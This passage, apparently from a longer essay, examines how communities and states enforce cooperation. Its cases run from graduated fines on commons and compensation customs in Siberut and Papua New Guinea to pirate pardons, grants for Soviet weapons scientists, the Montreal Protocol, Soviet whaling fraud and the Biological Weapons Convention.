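Under the usual economic theory of crime, penalties should be harsh where offenders are seldom caught, so that crime is unprofitable on average. Ostrom had studied policing for fifteen years and was puzzled to find commons where the first fine was too low to make stealing unprofitable. She came to see that fine as a message to the offender that somebody had noticed him and would probably notice others too, which makes it safer for him to keep obeying the rules. The fine also shows him that his neighbours still trust him. If they ignored the offence, others might start to cheat, but a heavy fine could turn a usually honest farmer in desperate need against the rules altogether. The person imposing the fine may also be in the same position one day and hope for similar treatment.

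*Water Theft As Social Insurance* (Donna and Espín-Sánchez, 2024) explains low fines as a form of social insurance rather than goodwill. It covers trials for water theft between 1851 and 1948 in Mula, a town in Murcia where farmers took turns as judges. The judges could impose any fine up to 25 pesetas, about a week's wages, but the average was 5, about a day's. Convicted farmers also paid for the water. Repeat offenders paid more than first offenders for the same offence. Judges were stricter with wealthy defendants, who were unlikely to need stolen water, and with anyone who stole from the poor.

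When guards catch every thief, a fine deters theft if it exceeds what the stolen water is worth to the thief. Suppose that water is worth 10 to a farmer in an ordinary year and 100 in a drought, when his trees would otherwise die, and that his neighbour loses 30 in either case if he steals it. If the fine is always 2, the farmer steals every year. If it is always 150, he never steals, and in a drought he loses trees worth 100 so that his neighbour can keep water worth 30.

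Now suppose the fine is 2 for a first theft and 150 for any later one. A farmer with a clean record can steal cheaply once, and he does best to save that chance for a drought, when he would gain 100 − 2 = 98. If one year in ten brings a drought and his discount factor is 0.9, his clean record is worth V today, where

V = 0.9 × (0.1 × 98 + 0.9 × V)

This puts V, the value of his clean record, at about 46. With the fine of 2, he therefore loses about 48 by stealing for the first time. He won't steal water worth 10 to him, but he will steal to save his trees.

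The system works only if someone keeps records, the farmer expects to stay, and the community can withstand the first offence, as it can when a thief takes one turn of water. It helps the farmer only once, since he would lose his trees in a second drought. Mula was unusual in auctioning its water separately from the land, and Donna and Espín-Sánchez warn that their results may not apply to most irrigation communities in Mediterranean Spain. They note that Glick found no large punishments for repeat offenders in Castellón. Fines there were small and flexible but apparently did not rise with each offence, so escalation can't explain why theft was rare.

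### Ninety-one studies of the principles

Ostrom drew her principles from cases she already knew, so they needed testing on others. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 later studies and scored their support for the principles from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. Detailed case studies were more supportive, averaging 3.85, than the nine purely theoretical papers, which averaged 2.33.

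They also coded 77 individual cases, splitting three of the principles in two. A case counted in favour of a principle if the community followed it and succeeded, or did not follow it and failed. Many cases lacked information about some principles, so the totals differ from principle to principle.

| Principle | Cases for | Cases against | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries: users | 53 | 10 | 5.3 |
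| Clear boundaries: resource | 29 | 13 | 2.2 |
| Rules suit local conditions | 25 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 20 | 2 | 10.0 |
| Users can change the rules | 36 | 13 | 2.8 |
| Monitors are present | 50 | 13 | 3.8 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 35 | 3 | 11.7 |
| Graduated sanctions | 25 | 11 | 2.3 |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | 32 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Right to organise | 35 | 16 | 2.2 |
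| Nested organisations | 34 | 17 | 2.0 |

Who the monitors answer to seems to matter more than whether there are monitors. In Nepal, the users of Jylachitti Forest hired, paid and supervised their own guards. At Dhulkhel Forest, where local authorities paid the guards and the users did not supervise them, people were beginning to take too much timber.

The evidence for graduated sanctions is weaker. Thirteen of 17 successful communities had them, but so did 7 of 19 that failed. Having them on paper may not be enough. Three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, all had graduated sanctions in their rules, but only the successful one applied them strictly. Cheap ways to settle disputes existed in 26 of 28 successful communities, but also in 8 of 14 that failed.

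These correlations can mislead. One study of 95 community forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when their forests were already in trouble. Villagers may likewise stop collecting fines when a commons is collapsing for other reasons. The reviewers worked at Indiana University, where Ostrom and her colleagues had built their own database of commons, but they took some care to limit bias by having two people score each study and using the lower score when the two disagreed.

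Some critics thought clear boundaries were too rigid for herders in the Sahel, who share overlapping pastures and negotiate access as they need it. Ostrom replied that a boundary can shift with the seasons and still be well defined. Others said the list left out trust and the influence of outside markets, which can make people depend less on the common and on one another. In one district of Zimbabwe, people preferred to spend their time negotiating a consensus on water rather than imposing penalties. Cox and colleagues accepted that the list was incomplete and thought following it made success more likely but did not guarantee it. They could not answer the objection that principles drawn from villages may fail at a larger scale, because they had not studied any large systems.

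### Rule books from 24 European commons

Most of this evidence covers no more than a few decades. *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) used rule books to follow 24 commons over several centuries. It counted each time commoners made, changed or repeated a rule, which it called a "regulatory activity", and checked whether a penalty went with it. It also distinguished graduated sanctions from differentiated ones, which depend on who broke the rule or on circumstances such as whether the offence happened at night.

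| | Netherlands | Spain | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Regulatory activities with a sanction | 42% | 45% | 79% |
| Graduated sanctions | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Differentiated sanctions | 1% | 27% | 0% |

In June 1621, the commoners of Exel, in the eastern Netherlands, noted that some people were keeping too many sheep and set graduated fines. They decided to count everyone's sheep on St Lambert's Day in September, or on the customary date. An owner would pay 6 stuivers for each sheep over his limit the first time and 12 the second time, while the rule left the third penalty open. The commoners named officials to carry this out, including the chairman and clerk of their assembly. They didn't need daily patrols because one count a year would be enough to identify who had broken the rule.

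In 1704 the commoners of Raalterwoold put up markers on their marshland and set a fine of 2 gold guilders for anyone who grazed sheep or cut turf inside them. Sworn members who failed to report an offence had to pay 8 guilders. The higher fine is Axelrod's metanorm in a more practical form, because it applied only to people who had taken on the job of reporting, so the assembly had just a few people to check.

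Rules like the one at Exel were exceptions. More than half the regulatory activities in the Netherlands and Spain carried no penalty, and the Dutch share fell over time, while in England nearly every late rule had one. De Moor and colleagues think self-government explains the difference. Dutch commoners made their own rules at annual meetings and Spanish villagers did so through their councils, so they understood the reasons for a rule and felt responsible for it. English commoners had less control because the local manor court made the rules and punished offenders, though some commoners sat on its juries.

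This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of three countries that differed in many other ways, including the kinds of records that survive. English rules survive in the papers of courts, whose business included penalties, while the Dutch books also contain the minutes of meetings. The records can't fully explain the differences in how often rules carried penalties, because the Spanish rules come from formal lists that often included penalties, yet fewer than half of those rules carried one.

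The study has other limits. It covers few commons in each country, from a small number of regions. The archives don't record informal sanctions such as gossip, and the surviving documents may not cover a common's whole life. The English commons have an average recorded lifespan of 154 years, although the study required at least 180. Rule books also don't show what fines officials charged, which in Castellón were far lower than the regulations allowed.

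All 24 commons lasted a long time, so the study shows that a common could survive for centuries with hardly any written graduated sanctions. It can't show whether such sanctions improve a common's chances, because it includes no failed commons for comparison. Cox and colleagues included failed commons and found a moderate association between graduated sanctions and success. Part of the disagreement is also about definitions, because Ostrom's principle refers to the "context" of an offence and so would cover some of the Spanish penalties that De Moor and colleagues class as differentiated rather than graduated.

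Van Klingeren and Buskens (2023), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, tested the effect more directly in a laboratory experiment. Participants shared a common-pool resource under either strict sanctions or graduated ones, which depended on a player's history of offences. Graduated sanctions were more effective in the long term. The experiment only partly supported the idea that sanctions work better when players choose them. The result favours Ostrom, but the players, unlike villagers, did not have to live near the people they punished.

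### How many of the commons ended

Guards and fines could not protect commoners from changes in the law. During the nineteenth century, artificial fertiliser and machinery made it worthwhile to grow crops on land that had been too poor or too laborious to farm. Governments encouraged this, and some ordered it. In England, the Enclosure Act of 1773 had already strengthened the laws that let landowners turn commons into private land, and it gave large landowners almost complete power over the decision. Dutch laws of 1810 and 1837 taxed uncultivated land heavily and offered generous deductions to anyone who cultivated it, so a common could become too expensive to hold even if it was in good condition and its members kept every rule.

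Most Dutch commons disappeared in the second quarter of the nineteenth century. The main exception, Het Gooi, lasted until 1979. In Japan, villages held about 12 million hectares in common between 1600 and 1867 but only about 3 million by the 1980s, after many had sold, leased or divided their land. McKean had found no Japanese common that suffered ecological ruin while it was still a common. Spain's mountain commons fared better than the Dutch ones, largely because the land was too steep to be worth ploughing.

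## Compensation, pardons and payment for compliance

The villagers of Hirano usually fined a thief and let him stay, because he was more useful to them as a member than as an outcast. Absorption goes further by ending a defection without punishment. The offender may compensate the victim and stay, or the group may pardon him on condition that he stops. A group can also pay likely defectors to comply, as the Montreal Protocol's fund does for poorer countries that give up chemicals that harm the ozone layer.

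The usual objection to pardons and payments is that they encourage more defection, as buying off the free rider would in the token game. Payments also attract people who were never going to defect. Suppose a group can't tell real threats from pretenders, so it pays 10 to each person who might otherwise do damage worth 50. It breaks even if one in five of them is a real threat, and loses if fewer are. A group facing enormous damage can therefore afford to pay many pretenders.

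A group can limit the problem by making the offer once, setting a deadline, covering only past offences and punishing those who refuse. These limits work only if people believe the group will keep to them. Compensation mostly avoids the problem because the offender pays.

### Pigs, trees and cooking pots

The Mentawai grow sago and raise pigs in the rainforest of Siberut, an island off Sumatra. When someone steals a pig or commits adultery, the injured person usually demands a payment called *tulou*, made in animals, trees or iron cooking pots. By custom, half of it replaces what the victim lost and half is a penalty, so a thief owes twice what he took.

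The anthropologist Manvir Singh collected details of 444 offences, mostly through interviews in 2017. In *Punitive justice serves to restore reciprocal cooperation in three small-scale societies*, Fitouchi and Singh (2023) found 302 of the cases reliable enough to analyse, and a third party did not punish the offender in any of them. The victim or the victim's close family demanded payment. Outsiders served as mediators in about half of the 217 cases with enough information. The mediator, often a shaman or an elder, could carry demands back and forth so that angry families did not have to meet.

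In one case a man's deer trap killed the only cow in the area, worth about ten large sows. The owner demanded two cows, a chainsaw, several pigs and much else. Two local officials led the discussion in front of some thirty people, and at one point the two sides shouted at each other about old accusations of sorcery. After everyone had calmed down, the officials suggested dropping the chainsaw and one cow from the demand, and the owner's eldest son agreed, saying that he wanted good relations. Nobody on the trapper's side had a cow, so they promised to save up for one. The discussion took about two and a half hours.

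The mediators could not force anyone to pay, and about 17% of the offences ended without payment. That weakens *tulou* as a deterrent. A thief who owes twice what he stole loses on average only if he pays for more than half his thefts. If 17% of identified thieves pay nothing, victims must identify the thief in about 60% of thefts to make stealing unprofitable. That rate may be realistic in a village, but hardly in a city.

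### Neighbours who help the offender pay

The Enga, about half a million people in the highlands of Papua New Guinea, can take disputes to state courts backed by police and prisons. Most prefer village courts, where local leaders hear cases in the open air before 30 to 200 people. *The role of third parties in norm enforcement in customary courts* (Wiessner, 2020) examines 333 cases from three of these village courts. In 46% of the cases, somebody had already retaliated violently. The magistrates concentrated on compensation and restoring relations, and never called the police or recommended jail.

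The courts seldom check whether anyone obeys their orders, so the community largely decides what the offender pays. In the 42 cases Wiessner followed up, the offender's side paid more than the court had ordered in 27 and less in ten. In three others, the parties settled privately for far more than the court could have ordered. Most offenders had help, and 39% of the helpers were distant relatives or unrelated. Some helpers wanted to build a reputation, and many wanted the trouble to end. They spent money to get the offender out of difficulty, unlike third parties in laboratory experiments, who spend money to hurt an offender.

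Such generosity could encourage people to offend, but neighbours who share a first offender's debt leave a habitual offender to pay the whole sum himself. In three of the 42 cases nobody helped, because the person who owed the money was stingy, uncooperative or a repeat offender. Repeat offenders therefore pay more, as they do under the rising fines of some village commons, although no one has to keep a schedule of penalties.

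Wiessner argues that if the Enga punished a wrongdoer, the victim would get nothing and the community might lose a useful member. She accepts that restoring relations does not remove dangerous people, and she left murder and tribal fighting out of this analysis. Compensation may also make peace between two families while leaving a woman with the man who beat her. Domestic violence came up in 55% of the marriage cases, and the magistrates tried hard to keep couples with children together, although 27% of these cases ended in divorce, some because the woman's life was in danger.

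### A debt to one person or to everyone

Fitouchi and Singh propose that penalties in small societies mainly repair relations between offender and victim. The payment compensates the victim and calms the wish for revenge, while custom keeps it low enough for the offender to accept. Many other theories hold that societies punish to enforce norms by making free riding unprofitable, but these, they argue, don't explain why the victim should receive anything. A thief who had to throw two pigs into the sea would lose as much as one who handed them over. As they predicted, the Mentawai were less likely to pay *tulou* within a clan, where relatives have other reasons to go on cooperating.

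Their evidence from the Kiowa, bison hunters of the American Great Plains, is more mixed. In 1935, older Kiowa described 91 offences to researchers, decades after many of them had happened. Victims received compensation in 23 cases, but in 42 somebody harmed the offender or withdrew support, which is the reverse of what the theory predicts. Third parties punished an offender, or credibly threatened to, in only eight cases. Seven of those were among the 22 offences that threatened the whole tribe, such as treason or disturbing a bison hunt, and the other was among the 69 private disputes.

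This difference matters more than the overall rarity of third-party punishment. The theory of norm enforcement poorly explains how these societies deal with theft and adultery, but it may still be right about free riding, because compensation needs a victim to receive it and free riding often has no single victim. The Mentawai almost never demand *tulou* from someone who fails to share food, although sharing food is central to their life together. A Turkana raider who runs away has wronged the whole war party, so he doesn't owe compensation to any particular person.

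Singh's method also skewed his sample towards orderly settlements, because he first asked people about payments they had made or demanded, and the 302 cases exclude offences that set off a counter-attack. Even so, if outsiders had regularly punished thieves, some sign of it should have appeared in the data.

### The king's pardon

Few pirates could have compensated their victims, who were scattered around the Atlantic. After Britain made peace with France in 1713, the navy discharged nearly three-quarters of its sailors, and some of them turned to piracy. Their main base was Nassau in the Bahamas, which had no effective government.

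In September 1717 George I offered to pardon piracies committed before 5 January 1718 if the pirate surrendered within a year. After that year, anyone who captured a pirate captain would earn £100, and anyone who captured an ordinary crewman £20. A pirate who handed over his own captain would get £200, so a captain who refused the pardon had reason to fear his crew.

Captain Vincent Pearse of the Royal Navy reached Nassau in February 1718 and recorded the surrender of 209 pirates. More surrendered to Woodes Rogers, the new governor, who arrived in July with warships and soldiers, and others surrendered to governors elsewhere. There is no reliable total, but several hundred probably accepted a pardon. The historian Marcus Rediker estimates that about 2,000 pirates were active at the time.

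There is also no reliable count of the pirates who took the pardon and then went back to piracy, but they included some of the most notorious. Blackbeard and Stede Bonnet took the pardon in North Carolina and were robbing ships again within months. Pearse had captured Charles Vane and released him as a sign of good faith, but Vane soon returned to piracy. When Rogers's ships appeared, Vane sent a burning ship towards them and escaped.

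Rogers then used pardoned men against the rest. He commissioned Benjamin Hornigold, a former pirate captain, to hunt those who had returned to piracy. In December 1718 a court in Nassau tried ten of Hornigold's prisoners, and Rogers had eight of them hanged in front of their old companions. A naval party had killed Blackbeard in November, and the authorities hanged Bonnet in December and Vane in 1721.

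An invented example shows why the pardon needed this force behind it. A pirate makes 30 a year, while an honest sailor makes 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, honest work is worth 100 today. If a pirate faces a chance *q* each year of capture and death, piracy is worth

30/(1 − 0.9(1 − q))

At a 10% risk that is about 158, so he refuses the pardon, but at 30% it is about 81, so he accepts. He switches from refusing to accepting at a risk of about 22%. Without a pardon, though, even a high risk might not persuade him to stop, because the authorities could still hang him for what he had already done.

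The pardon broke up the base at Nassau, but it did not end piracy. Rediker estimates that 1,500 to 2,000 pirates were still active in 1719–22, and the number fell below 200 only in 1726, after the authorities had hanged at least 400. In December 1718 the Crown also weakened its own deadline by extending the offer to the following July, which suggested to pirates that they could safely wait.

### Grants for weapons scientists

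When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, tens of thousands of scientists who knew how to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons lost much of their income. As late as 1996, staff at Russia's second-largest nuclear research centre had gone more than five months without pay, according to PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region. Western governments feared that some of these scientists would sell their knowledge to countries such as Iran, Iraq or North Korea.

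In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. From 1994 it paid weapons scientists to do civilian research, for example on cancer drugs and reactor safety. According to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the auditing arm of the US Congress, senior weapons scientists received $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian wage was about $4. The centre paid the money directly into their bank accounts.

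The best evidence on whether such grants worked comes from *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005), which surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists between November 2002 and January 2003. About one in five said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. According to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, the Wilson Center's summary of a talk Ball gave in 2004, the share was 12% among scientists who had received a Western grant and 25% among those who had not. Scientists with Western grants were also less willing than those with only Russian grants.

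The 13-percentage-point gap is large, but grants may not have caused all of it. Western reviewers chose whom to fund, and the scientists they preferred may have had better prospects at home anyway. The interviewers also told people that the survey was meant to evaluate Western programmes, so grant holders might have hesitated to admit an interest in working in Iran. Scientists who said they would consider a job there also might not have taken one.

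The survey's sample was also limited. Gerber and Ball (2008), in *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, explain that it came from 20 "open" institutes, which did both civilian and military research. The Ministry of Atomic Energy kept interviewers out of its own institutes, so the survey missed many of the people Western governments feared most. However, Ball reported that scientists who had worked on weapons were no more or less willing to go than the others.

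By the end of 2007 the centre had funded projects worth $785 million with 69,218 participants, or about $11,000 each. If grants changed the minds of 13 in every 100 scientists, the centre spent roughly $87,000 per changed mind. This estimate is crude, partly because the survey also covered other Western grants, but it would be a low price for keeping even a few bomb designers at home.

### Did the money keep weapons institutes alive?

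Critics thought the grants might be supporting the work they were meant to replace. GAO found that three-quarters of the senior scientists on US-funded projects in 2000 spent four and a half months or less on them that year. Auditors had no right to ask what the scientists did the rest of the time. Four biological weapons institutes under Russia's Ministry of Defence had never proposed a project, so the offer did not reach their staff.

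The US Department of Energy ran a separate programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which drew heavier criticism. In a 1999 report, summarised in Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, the GAO contended that some scientists paid under the programme were still helping weapons programmes in Russia and other countries. Congress then barred the department from paying anyone working on chemical or biological weapons or the missiles to deliver them. It also barred payments to any scientist or institute that had been in contact with a "country of proliferation concern" about weapons of mass destruction.

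Eight years later, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) reported on 97 of the programme's projects. Of the 6,453 people paid, 54% claimed no experience with such weapons, and they received about $10 million of the $25 million. About 15% were born in 1970 or later, too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at ten institutes in Russia and Ukraine said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, who might otherwise have moved to the West. Representative John Dingell, quoted in Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008), said the programme might have "perversely funded a younger generation" of weapons scientists.

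Officials at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which took part in the programme, replied that older experts can pass on what they know, so younger colleagues matter too. That is true, but the same reasoning would justify paying almost anyone at a weapons institute for ever. The audits show that the Energy Department paid many people who posed little risk and could not rule out that its money subsidised weapons work, but they do not show that the money led more scientists to go abroad.

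### The price of saying no

| Case | Why accept? | What did refusal risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Mentawai and Enga offenders | They kept their relationships and could repair their reputations | Feuds, seizure of property and loss of neighbours' help |
| Pirates | They escaped the gallows for past crimes | Pursuit, betrayal by their crews and hanging |
| Weapons scientists | They earned several times the average wage and could stay in their field | Mainly the loss of the grant |

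Of the three cases, the scientists' depended most on an attractive offer. The United States could stop paying a scientist who dealt with Iran, but it could not punish him in Russia, and it might never find out. Pirates who broke their word soon gave themselves away, because they had to rob ships to make a living. An Enga offender who did not pay had to face the victim's family, who knew exactly what he owed.

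Payments are also harder to end than an offer of pardon, which can expire on a fixed date, because a scientist still has his knowledge when the grant runs out. In 2007 GAO found that the Energy Department had no plan for ending its programme, although a senior Russian atomic official had said that Russia no longer needed it. The department was still funding 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department considered able to manage without American help.

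## Enforcing treaties against states that cheat

The United States could not punish a scientist in Russia for breaking his word, and it had even less power over the Russian government. No higher authority can force a state to keep a treaty. The International Court of Justice hears a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and it depends on the United Nations Security Council to enforce its judgments. In 1986 the court ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully against Nicaragua, and the United States then vetoed a Council resolution calling on it to comply. Most treaties also let a member withdraw after giving notice, and nobody can force a state to join.

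The economist Scott Barrett reasoned in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that if no third party can enforce an environmental treaty, the treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning that each state does better by joining than by staying out, and by complying than by cheating.

An invented example shows how demanding this is. Suppose 20 countries each decide whether to cut pollution. A cut costs the country that makes it 10 and brings a benefit of 3 to every country, including that one. If all 20 cut, each gains 60 − 10 = 50, but a country that cuts alone loses 7. Now suppose some of them form a treaty and decide together whether to cut. Three members would lose 1 each by cutting, so they would not do it. Four members would gain 2 each, and none of them would leave, because the other three would then stop cutting. But an outsider gets 12 for doing nothing and would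 get only 5 as the fifth member. The treaty therefore stops at four members, and the 20 countries together gain 200 instead of 1,000. Barrett's more general models also suggested that such treaties can achieve little.

The members could pay others to join. Joining costs an outsider 7, but its cut brings the other 19 countries 57 between them, so they can afford to cover its loss. They could also refuse to trade with outsiders, which is a form of outcasting. If an outsider loses 1 in trade for each member of the treaty, it stays out while there are four members but does better to join once there are eight. A treaty that starts large enough can then grow until it includes everyone. (This ignores what the members lose by giving up the trade.)

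### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used both methods. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. It came into force only after at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no country had to join a small, weak treaty. Members had to stop trading with non-members in CFCs and products containing them.

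Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, pointed out that the members never had to carry out that threat. Outsiders believed it because the members had a selfish reason to act on it. Without the ban, CFC production could have moved to countries outside the treaty. From 1990 the Multilateral Fund also paid developing countries' compliance costs, and rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to it by July 2007. Every country eventually joined the treaty.

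Barrett also thought that the circumstances were unusually favourable. Ozone loss harms every country, mainly through skin cancer, and replacing CFCs was fairly cheap. The companies that made CFCs were also best placed to sell the substitutes. The protocol is therefore good evidence that trade threats and payments can sustain a treaty when compliance is cheap, but weaker evidence about treaties that require large sacrifices.

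In 1995 Russia announced that it would miss the Montreal Protocol's deadline of 1 January 1996 for ending CFC production. Its economy had collapsed, and smugglers were already selling Russian CFCs in the West. The other members bargained with Russia instead of expelling it, and accepted a delay on condition that it reported its production, followed a schedule and exported CFCs only to some other former Soviet republics. Russian delegates objected to the export limit, but foreign donors helped pay to convert and close the factories, and Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000. Leniency made sense because Russia had admitted the problem in advance and needed the money, but members have much less to bargain with when a government hides its violation.

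### Tracing a banned gas

Members of the protocol report their own CFC production, and according to those reports it had ended worldwide by 2010. Scientists could check this independently because two networks measure the gases in the air at 13 remote sites. One of these gases, CFC-11, still leaks from old foam and cooling equipment, but with no new production its concentration should have fallen faster and faster. Instead, the decline slowed from about 2013, according to the *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) from NOAA, the US agency that runs one of the networks.

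Several measurements suggested that the emissions came from eastern Asia. The difference in CFC-11 between the northern and southern hemispheres grew, so the source had to be in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, autumn air with more CFC-11 also contained more of other industrial gases, and some of that air had come from eastern Asia. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan were close enough to detect individual plumes of pollution, which researchers traced back using wind records. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) attributed at least 40 to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

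| CFC-11 emissions, thousand tonnes a year | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Peak years, from 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, then found out who was using the gas by speaking to makers of insulating foam and their suppliers. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) reports that 18 companies in ten provinces confirmed using CFC-11. According to PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use*, they said it made better foam and typically saved about $150 a tonne, and one company had put up a sign calling its factory a farm. Companies that broke the law for such a small saving presumably saw little risk of punishment, so even moderate enforcement might have changed their minds.

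CFC-11 emissions fell quickly after scientists announced in May 2018 that they had been increasing. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) reported a drop of 26% in a single year. Chinese officials reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of production facilities, according to the science news service idw, but their inspectors found only very small amounts compared with what the atmospheric data implied. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) reported that emissions of chemicals associated with making CFC-11 had started to fall one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did, so some factories may have cut production before the scandal became public.

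Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the global fall, with a wide margin of error. Nobody has identified where the rest occurred because the stations don't cover the whole world. If the reductions last, Montzka and colleagues expect the episode to add less than 2.5% to the ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere.

The other members did not restrict trade with China, so exposure seems to have been enough. But the known cheats were companies, and their government had the power to stop them. Exposure may do much less when the government itself is cheating.

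### Whales missing from the reports

For about thirty years, the Soviet government cheated on the whaling convention it had signed in 1946. Each country reported its own catches to the International Whaling Commission. In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Ivashchenko and Clapham compared those reports with formerly secret Soviet records and interviewed whalers and scientists. They estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and failed to report 178,726 of them.

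| Soviet catches | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback whales, Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right whales, Antarctic | 4 | 3,368 |
| Fin whales, Antarctic | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| Sperm whales, North Pacific | 132,505 | 157,680 |
| Right whales, North Pacific | 11 | 681 |

The fleets overreported their catch of fin whales, which they could legally hunt, perhaps so that their reported totals would match the products they brought home.

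State planners set catch targets without considering how many whales were left. Crews who met their target earned a bonus worth 25 to 60% of their salary, and a good catch often became the next year's target. Some of the government inspectors who sailed with the fleets tried to enforce the rules. In 1968 inspectors with one fleet forbade killing undersized sperm whales, but a deputy minister told them to do whatever was necessary to meet the target.

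Many foreigners suspected cheating, though probably not on this scale. In the early 1960s the commission asked three scientists to assess the whale stocks, and they found the Soviet figures so inconsistent that they ignored most of them. A Soviet captain told one of the three, Sidney Holt, not to waste too much time trying to make sense of the numbers. In 1960 Norwegian whalers and officials discussed why Soviet delegates kept voting for strict limits, and some concluded that the Soviet Union wanted to restrain its competitors.

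Nobody made a formal accusation. The Norwegians feared that the Soviet Union would leave the convention, and the rules provided only for countries to report their own violations. This is second-order free riding, since every whaling country would have gained from exposing the fraud, but the accuser risked being blamed for wrecking the treaty.

Norway proposed international observers for whaling in 1954, but they did not begin work until 1972. Soviet delegates, often with Japanese support, kept finding reasons for delay. In a secret report, Soviet scientists cited an estimate that 60% of the kills by the country's Antarctic fleets broke the rules, and they expected observers to end those catches. The largest frauds did stop in 1972. But Japan and the Soviet Union supplied the observers for each other's ships while Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. According to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial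 Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*, crews distracted observers with vodka, and some observers agreed to record three undersized whales as two larger ones.

The full story emerged only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1993 Alexei Yablokov, science adviser to Boris Yeltsin, told the American biologist Robert Brownell about the false reports, according to NOAA Fisheries, and Yablokov made them public the next year. The Soviet Union was never penalized, though its whalers also ran short of whales. Whaling stations on the coasts of Australia and New Zealand suffered sooner and had to close in the early 1960s because so few humpbacks were left. Because Soviet fleets also reported many of the female sperm whales they killed as males, the commission lowered the minimum length to encourage whalers to take more females, which were already badly depleted.

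### Germ weapons under a treaty that banned them

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and possession of germ weapons but provided no inspections. Britain's draft had included them, but American and Soviet negotiators took them out. The arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg told the U.S. House of Representatives, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), that Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme came to include five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, many of them under Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organisation.

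The Soviet leaders may have believed that the United States was cheating too. In the late 1960s the United States spread false hints that it had a secret germ-weapons programme. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call this deception "a horrendous mistake". Their history of the Soviet programme is the subject of FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

Leaders at the top of the government knew about the programme. Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy chief, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* that nearly every important state institution took part. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that the foreign and defence ministers discussed how to conceal the programme, and that Mikhail Gorbachev received a memo about it in May 1990.

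Outsiders had an early warning in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States could not prove otherwise. Much better evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of the institutes, defected to Britain. The American and British governments protested privately the following May. Alibek helped to prepare a false reply and took it to Victor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. According to a presentation by CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland, Karpov replied that he knew "none of what is written here is true". Alibek defected in 1992.

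The Soviet Union faced almost no consequences for breaching the Biological Weapons Convention. Under the convention, a state that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. Britain and the United States also avoided a public confrontation, partly because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev, and the British press did not name the defector Vladimir Pasechnik until January 1993. Yeltsin had banned the work in 1992, but The Spectator (1993) reported signs that people were disobeying him. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not rule out that Russia still keeps part of the programme.

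A violator that expects to stay hidden this long has little to fear from retaliation. If each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma is a year and discovery takes 14 years, as it did from 1975 to Pasechnik's defection, cooperation needs a discount factor of about 0.95, compared with 0.5 when discovery takes one round. Even that assumes that punishment follows discovery. Germ weapons are also harder to detect than CFCs because much of the same equipment can make vaccines, and a well-run weapons laboratory releases nothing for a distant station to measure.

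### States that never tried to build a bomb

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers. The other members promise not to build nuclear weapons and to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports the argument that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

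In the late 1970s the United States began to back up the treaty with laws threatening to cut off aid to countries that sought nuclear weapons. Pakistan and North Korea both built bombs despite these sanctions, but Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that judging the sanctions by such cases is misleading because it leaves out the countries that never started a weapons program.

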